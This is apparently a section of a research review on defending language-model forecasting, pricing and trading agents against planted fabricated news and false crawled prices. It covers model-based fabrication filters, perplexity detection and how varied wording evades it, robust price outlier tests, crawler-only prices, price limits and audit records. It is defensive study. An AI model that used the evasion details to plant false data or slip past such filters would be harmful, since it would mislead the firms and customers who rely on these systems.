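Firms that can't split a search index can still screen the results before their model reads them. Any firm can also check the numbers it collects and limit what its systems do with them.

### Asking a model whether a passage is fabricated

Microsoft and NVIDIA offer software that scans retrieved documents before a model uses them. Zhang and Stadie point out that these products look for hidden instructions, sensitive data and irrelevant text, so a false news report would pass. Their own filter, which they also combined with partitioned retrieval, looks for fabrications. The forecasting model first judges each retrieved passage, and software removes the ones the model flags.

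As noted earlier, the models flagged on average 98% of planted articles and 46% of genuine news, but results varied widely between models. GLM-5.3 Flash flagged only 20% of the genuine passages but missed 8% of the planted articles. Claude Sonnet 5 caught every planted article but flagged 68% of the genuine passages.

Zhang and Stadie tested the full filter with the three cheaper models. It removed 99.7% of planted articles and cut the reversal rate on share forecasts from 74% to 23%, close to the 20% rate when the system never retrieved the planted article. It also removed 34% of genuine passages and 47% of the fresh genuine articles used as controls. The models can't verify events that happened after their training, so they have trouble distinguishing real news from invented news. A firm that uses this filter therefore loses much of the genuine recent news.

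When there were no planted articles, the filter changed 27% of decisions, while a simple re-run changed 18%. Many forecasts also became too small to act on.

The filter did not help against genuine articles with one altered fact. It removed 35% of them, almost the same share as of ordinary genuine passages, so it showed no sign of detecting the alteration. The altered articles reversed 32% of opposing forecasts with or without the filter. Switching to this method would still make an attacker less effective, because wholly invented articles reversed 74% without the filter.

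The models did much better when they were told that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, and they picked the right one 94% of the time. They seem able to rank passages by how suspicious they look but not to decide how many to reject. A firm could use the ranking to choose what an analyst reads first, though Zhang and Stadie did not test this.

### Why most removed passages are genuine

The forced tests put one planted article among five passages. Planted articles are presumably much rarer in a normal news feed, which changes what a flag means:

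share of removed passages that are fabricated = s × d ÷ (s × d + (1 − s) × f)

Here *s* is the share of passages that are fabricated, *d* is the share of fabricated passages that the filter removes, and *f* is the share of genuine passages that it removes. If one passage in five is fabricated, 42% of the removed passages are fabricated. If one in 1,000 is fabricated, the filter removes about 341 of every 1,000 passages, and only one of those is fabricated. Checking them all at two minutes each would take an analyst more than 11 hours. Even a filter with a tenth as many false alarms would remove 34 genuine passages along with the fabricated one.

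The analyst's queue is much shorter if the firm screens only passages that change a decision. In the forced tests, planted articles changed 64% of share decisions and fresh genuine articles changed 22%. At those rates, about 220 genuine passages out of the 1,000 would change a decision, and the filter would flag about 75 of them. The analyst would miss only planted articles that had no effect. The queue would probably be even shorter, because an ordinary passage changes fewer decisions than a fresh article at the top of the input.

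Screening also costs money. Zhang and colleagues calculated that checking every page a research agent retrieves would increase its language model calls by 33% to 61%. Checking only user-generated content would increase them by 7% to 11%.

### How predictable the text is

A cheaper method uses perplexity, the measure of unpredictability from the training experiments:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

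Here *p* is the probability the model gave each word after reading the words before it. A perplexity of 3 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if choosing among three equally likely words.

Machine-written text tends to be easy for a model to predict. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, the planted articles had a median perplexity of 2.9, compared with 8.9 for genuine news. A cutoff that discarded 5% of genuine articles removed every planted one. When a different model scored the articles, the filter still removed 92% of the planted ones.

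After Lu and Zhang changed a setting to vary the articles' wording more, the median perplexity rose to 5.8 and the filter caught only 31% of the articles. Those that got through reversed 67% of forecasts, compared with 74% for the original articles without any filter.

Perplexity hardly worked for detecting planted sentences in short forum text. Zhang and colleagues compared 300 genuine snippets with 300 that contained a planted sentence, using three measures of predictability. Depending on the measure, a randomly chosen planted snippet looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one 62% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Many existing filters would do even worse because they remove text with high perplexity. That works against the garbled strings in older attacks, but the planted sentences were more fluent than ordinary forum posts, so such a filter would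 discard the genuine posts first.

Length probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. A planted news article contains several hundred words of machine-written text, enough for a stable average score. A forum snippet is short and mostly genuine, so a planted sentence barely changes its score. Lu and Zhang also scored the articles with the model that wrote them, which gave them an advantage.

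Long articles can also pass if they are well written. Zhang and Stadie ran a detector of machine-written text on 230 news articles that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written for the prediction-market questions, with genuine passages as background. The detector placed 226 of them within the normal range for genuine news. Perplexity therefore catches careless attackers who use small models, but it also flags honest companies that draft their press releases with AI, because it measures style, not truth.

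### Checking the report or the model's internals

Zhang and colleagues also tried to detect manipulation by comparing finished research reports. The manipulated reports were more similar to clean reports on the same question than clean reports on related questions were to each other. The comparison is a little unfair because the questions differed, and two clean reports on the same question would make a better baseline. But manipulated reports would still be hard to detect this way, because the attack adds one recommendation and leaves the rest of the report unchanged.

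Lee and Park trained simple classifiers on the numbers that four open pricing models compute internally while reading their input. The best classifiers perfectly separated altered market data from normal data in all 11 comparisons. However, Lee and Park trained and tested them on the same kinds of alteration, and such classifiers might also flag honest market commentary as altered. Firms that rent a model over the internet usually can't use this method because they can't see the model's internal numbers.

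### Outliers and slow drift in prices

Prices are easier to screen than text because a firm can compare them directly. For example, a crawler might collect seven sellers' prices for a product: 98, 99, 100, 100, 101, 102 and a planted price of 60.

The common test, which counts standard deviations from the mean, fails here. The planted price of 60 pulls the mean down to 94 and raises the standard deviation to 15, so it is only 2.3 standard deviations from the mean. With seven prices, no value can be farther away than that, so a cutoff of three standard deviations would never flag anything.

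A more robust test uses medians:

score = 0.6745 × |price − median| ÷ median absolute deviation

The median price is 100. The prices differ from it by 40, 2, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 2, and the median of these differences, called the median absolute deviation, is 1. The factor 0.6745 makes the score comparable to a number of standard deviations when the data follow a bell curve. The planted price scores about 27, far above the common cutoff of 3.5.

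If the attacker plants a price of 97 instead, the score is about 2 and the price passes. In this market, any price between about 95 and 105 would pass. The false price in the earlier pricing example was 12% above the true one. It would score about 8 here and fail, but it would pass in a market where sellers' prices normally vary four times as much.

The test also gives a genuine flash sale at 60 the same score as a planted 60, so a high score is a reason to check a price, not to delete it. If more than half of the sellers charge the same price, the median absolute deviation is zero and the score can't be calculated, so the software needs a minimum value for the deviation. An attacker who controls most of the listings also controls the median, which makes the honest prices look like outliers.

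Comparing each price with the same seller's previous one will catch a sudden change but not a gradual one. For gradual changes, a firm can keep a running total of small deviations:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + reference price − today's price − allowance)

Suppose the reference price is 100, the allowance is 0.5, and the software raises an alarm when the total exceeds 5. An attacker lowers the displayed price by 0.5 a day. The total is 0 on the first day, then 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 5, and it sets off the alarm on the sixth day, when it reaches 7.5. The price is then 97, which the outlier test would accept. A second total with the signs reversed catches gradual increases. A competitor that is slowly cutting its prices would set off the same alarm as a manipulator. A larger allowance gives fewer false alarms but lets more manipulation through.

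### Prices that only crawlers see

None of these tests will catch a plausible false price that a shop shows only to crawlers. To find one, the firm has to open the page again as a customer would, from a second connection in the same region.

A single difference between the prices shown to the crawler and to an ordinary visitor proves little, because shops also vary prices for ordinary reasons. Repeating the comparison can rule out some of those reasons. Suppose a shop shows each new visitor one of two prices at random, with equal probability. The chance that five crawler visits all show the higher price and five ordinary visits all show the lower one is about 1 in 1,000. Each visit has to start without cookies from earlier visits, because many shops keep showing a returning visitor the same price.

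A consistent gap is a reason for the firm not to use the crawler's price, although it doesn't prove that the shop meant to deceive anyone. No one seems to have published a measurement of how many false prices this method finds. The method will miss a shop that also recognises the firm's second connection.

A receipt from a real purchase is better evidence, because a shop that charges a false price loses or gains real money. Buying everything would be expensive, but a firm can usually add a product to the basket and read the final price before paying.

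Official price statistics can serve as a rough check on a whole dataset. If scraped laptop prices fall by 6% in a month and the official index for computers falls by 1%, the firm should find out why, though a different mix of products could explain the gap. An index can't confirm any single price, and it is usually published too late to stop a decision that an agent makes within minutes.

Lu and Zhang suggest comparing forecasts with market or crowd forecasts, which sometimes provide a faster benchmark. When planted articles raised their model's probability that Tether would become insolvent to 95%, the prediction market's probability was 9%. An alarm for large gaps would have caught this case. But a firm that forecasts to beat the market will sometimes disagree with it for good reasons, and many business questions have no market.

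### Cleaning the input and limiting the price

Lee and Park tested two defences for pricing agents. The first cleans the market data before the agent reads it, mainly by deleting commentary and converting some unusual price formats. The second uses software to keep the agent's price at or above cost and between $1.00 and $2.50, and to limit price changes to 15% per round. The agent's instructions also state these limits.

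They measure the benefit with a mitigation rate:

mitigation rate = 1 − (change in the profit index with the defence ÷ change without it)

A rate of 100% means the attack no longer moves the index away from its original level. A negative rate means the defence made things worse. The rates below come from Lee and Park's results for the sentence about weak demand in two-firm markets. The table leaves out Gemma-2 27B because the sentence hardly affected that model.

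| Model | Index with cleaning | Mitigation | Index with price limits | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −1.41 | 53% | −1.85 | 85% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −1.07 | 61% | −1.87 | 4% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.37 | 82% | −1.74 | 35% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | −1.42 | 49% | −1.89 | 16% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −0.21 | 64% | −1.70 | 82% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | +0.15 | 95% | −1.66 | 9% |
| Mistral 7B | −1.45 | 86% | −1.74 | 75% |
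| Gemma-2 9B | +0.36 | 86% | −1.89 | 53% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.61 | 99% | −1.52 | 17% |
| GPT-4o | +0.08 | 79% | −1.60 | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.59 | 88% | −1.09 | −60% |

Cleaning probably works better than these rates suggest. It deletes the whole planted sentence, so the agent receives almost the same input as it would without an attack, and most of the remaining difference is likely to be chance. The experiment made cleaning easy, though, because every planted sentence carried the label "Market signal:" and the software removed lines with that label, which commentary in a real trade newsletter doesn't have.

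The price limits mainly stop an agent from selling at a loss. That helped the four smallest models, which had been pricing well below cost. Most of the larger models had settled near cost after the attack, and the limits allow a price equal to cost, so their firms still made almost no profit. The cap on each price change only delays the fall. A price that starts at 1.47 and drops by 15% per round reaches the floor of 1.00 in three of the simulation's 300 rounds.

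The 85% mitigation rate for Qwen-2.5 7B is misleading because this model priced badly even without an attack, and the limits happened to leave the attacked market near the same poor result. In a separate set of runs, Lee and Park applied the limits without an attack, and the model's index rose from −1.52 to +0.84. With the limits, the attack lowered the index from that higher level by about three times as much as it did without them. The same comparison gives mitigation rates of 38% for Llama-3.1 8B and 36% for Gemma-2 9B.

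A limit on the total change since a person last approved the price would be stronger than a limit per round. With a 15% limit on the total change, the price could fall from 1.47 only as far as 1.25. Under Lee and Park's demand formula, the firm would then earn 0.17 instead of 0.22 per round if its rival's price stayed at 1.47. Lee and Park didn't test such a rule, and it would slow the firm's response to a real price war until somebody approved a larger change.

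### Market history and position limits

Liu and colleagues gave their Bitcoin trading agent a way to compare news with the market's recent behaviour. Software summarised the past 30 trading days with measures such as volatility and the size of recent falls. It also found similar earlier periods and reported how prices moved afterwards. The agent read this summary before it traded.

With the summary, planted items fell from 69% to 42% of the news that the agent retrieved, and changed decisions fell from 16 (27%) to 11 (18%). The second drop could easily be chance, because the test covered 60 days of data for one asset. Liu and colleagues don't report a run with the summary but without planted news, which would show how many decisions the summary changes by itself.

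Checking an article against price history can reveal a false description of a recent trend. But this check can't verify a report that a chief executive was arrested this morning, because a true report would also describe a break from the past.

Position limits cap how much an agent can hold or trade, whatever it has read, so no one has to judge the news. Ren and colleagues note that EU rules already require investment firms to apply controls before an algorithm's orders reach the market. There seems to be no published test of position limits against planted news, but their effect on losses is easy to calculate. In Wang and Saxena's replay, a daily campaign of false news made the agent commit about $16,000 at a time. If the share then fell by 10%, the loss would be about $1,600, compared with $200 under a limit of $2,000 per position. The limit would cut the profit from genuine news in the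 same proportion.

A limit on the size of each order might also reduce the crashes in Wang and Saxena's simulated market, where every agent sold its whole holding at once. Many firms would need such limits, since one cautious firm can't slow the others.

### Which passage decided the output

A firm that suspects manipulation needs to know what its system read and which parts affected the decision. Ren and colleagues propose testing a firm's records by asking whether a reviewer could use them to reconstruct a single decision without relying on the agent's own account. They list ten kinds of record that would help, but found no study that keeps everything a reviewer would need.

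The most useful records for a system that reads the web are the exact text of each passage, its source and arrival time, the model's version and instructions, anything the agent took from memory, and any human approval. The firm should save the text itself, because a page can change after the crawler visits, and keep the records where the agent can't alter them.

An AI agent's memory needs particular care because false data stored there can affect later decisions. In Ren and colleagues' fictional example, a trading agent reads an altered headline on day 1 and records in its memory that the company's outlook is good. It buys shares on day 3 and again on day 5. A reviewer who checks only the news from day 5 would find nothing wrong.

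The agent's written explanation may name the passage that mattered, but it can be wrong. A stronger test repeats the decision without each passage in turn:

influence of a passage = output with all passages − output without that passage

Suppose a system forecasts a return of +3.0% from five passages. Removing any one of the first four leaves the forecast between +2.9% and +3.1%, but removing the fifth lowers it to +0.4%. The fifth passage shifts the forecast by 2.6 percentage points, so the firm should check it before trading. Because a language model's output varies from run to run, the firm has to run each version several times to check that a difference isn't due to chance.

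This test can miss two planted articles about the same event, because removing either one leaves the other in place. The software should therefore also remove all passages about one event together. The test costs more as the system reads more, so a firm whose agents read 22 passages each would probably run it only on large decisions.

The decisive step in a long run is harder to identify than the agent responsible for the failure. Ren and colleagues cite a test on failed runs by teams of agents in which the best method identified the agent 53.5% of the time but the step only 14.2% of the time.

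These records matter because an attack can leave average forecast accuracy unchanged. Even when accuracy does fall, the change can take years to detect. If it fell from 55% to 50%, a firm would need about 780 forecasts, or about three years at one per trading day, for an 80% chance of detecting the drop with an ordinary statistical test. Zhang and Stadie recommend monitoring the evidence behind each decision instead, because an attacked decision typically rests on one newly published passage. A firm could count such decisions each week and investigate a sudden rise.

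Zhang and Stadie also suggest a rule that gives less weight to events with a single source. With this rule, a system could act on doubts like those that the AIA Forecaster's supervisor recorded, which had no effect. They haven't tested the rule. Like partitioned retrieval, it would weaken the system's response to true exclusive reports.

### A routine for one suspicious price change

The following example is an illustration. It combines measures from the experiments with ordinary data checks, and nobody has tested the combination.

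A retailer sells a coffee machine for $200. Its crawler finds that a competitor's price has dropped from $199 to $165, and the pricing agent recommends a cut to $180.

1. Hold. The retailer's software repeats the decision without the competitor's new page, and the agent keeps the price at $200. The change therefore depends on one page that the crawler first saw an hour ago. A rule stops any change of more than 5% that depends on a single new page, so the shop's price stays at $200.
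2. Trace. The record shows that the crawler contacted the competitor's real domain, which rules out a forged publisher's name. The competitor had charged $199 for six weeks. A comparison site also lists $165, but it takes its prices from the competitor's page and adds no evidence.
3. Confirm. An employee opens the page several times from ordinary connections and puts the machine in the basket to see the final price.
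4. Act or discard. If the basket shows $165, the retailer can approve the cut. If it shows $199, the retailer keeps its own price and marks the collected one as false. If the employee can't tell, a manager decides by the end of the day.

Waiting to match a competitor's price cut loses money when the cut is real. Suppose the retailer earns $40 on each machine and a two-hour delay loses it two sales, or $80. If the cut is false and the retailer matches it for three days, selling 40 machines a day at $20 less, it gives up $2,400, ignoring any extra sales. With these numbers, the hold saves money on average if more than about 3% of such cuts are false. This threshold would need to be recalculated for a product with thinner margins or faster sales.

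A false price also casts doubt on older data. The retailer should search its records for every decision based on the same page, then check the other prices it has collected from that competitor.
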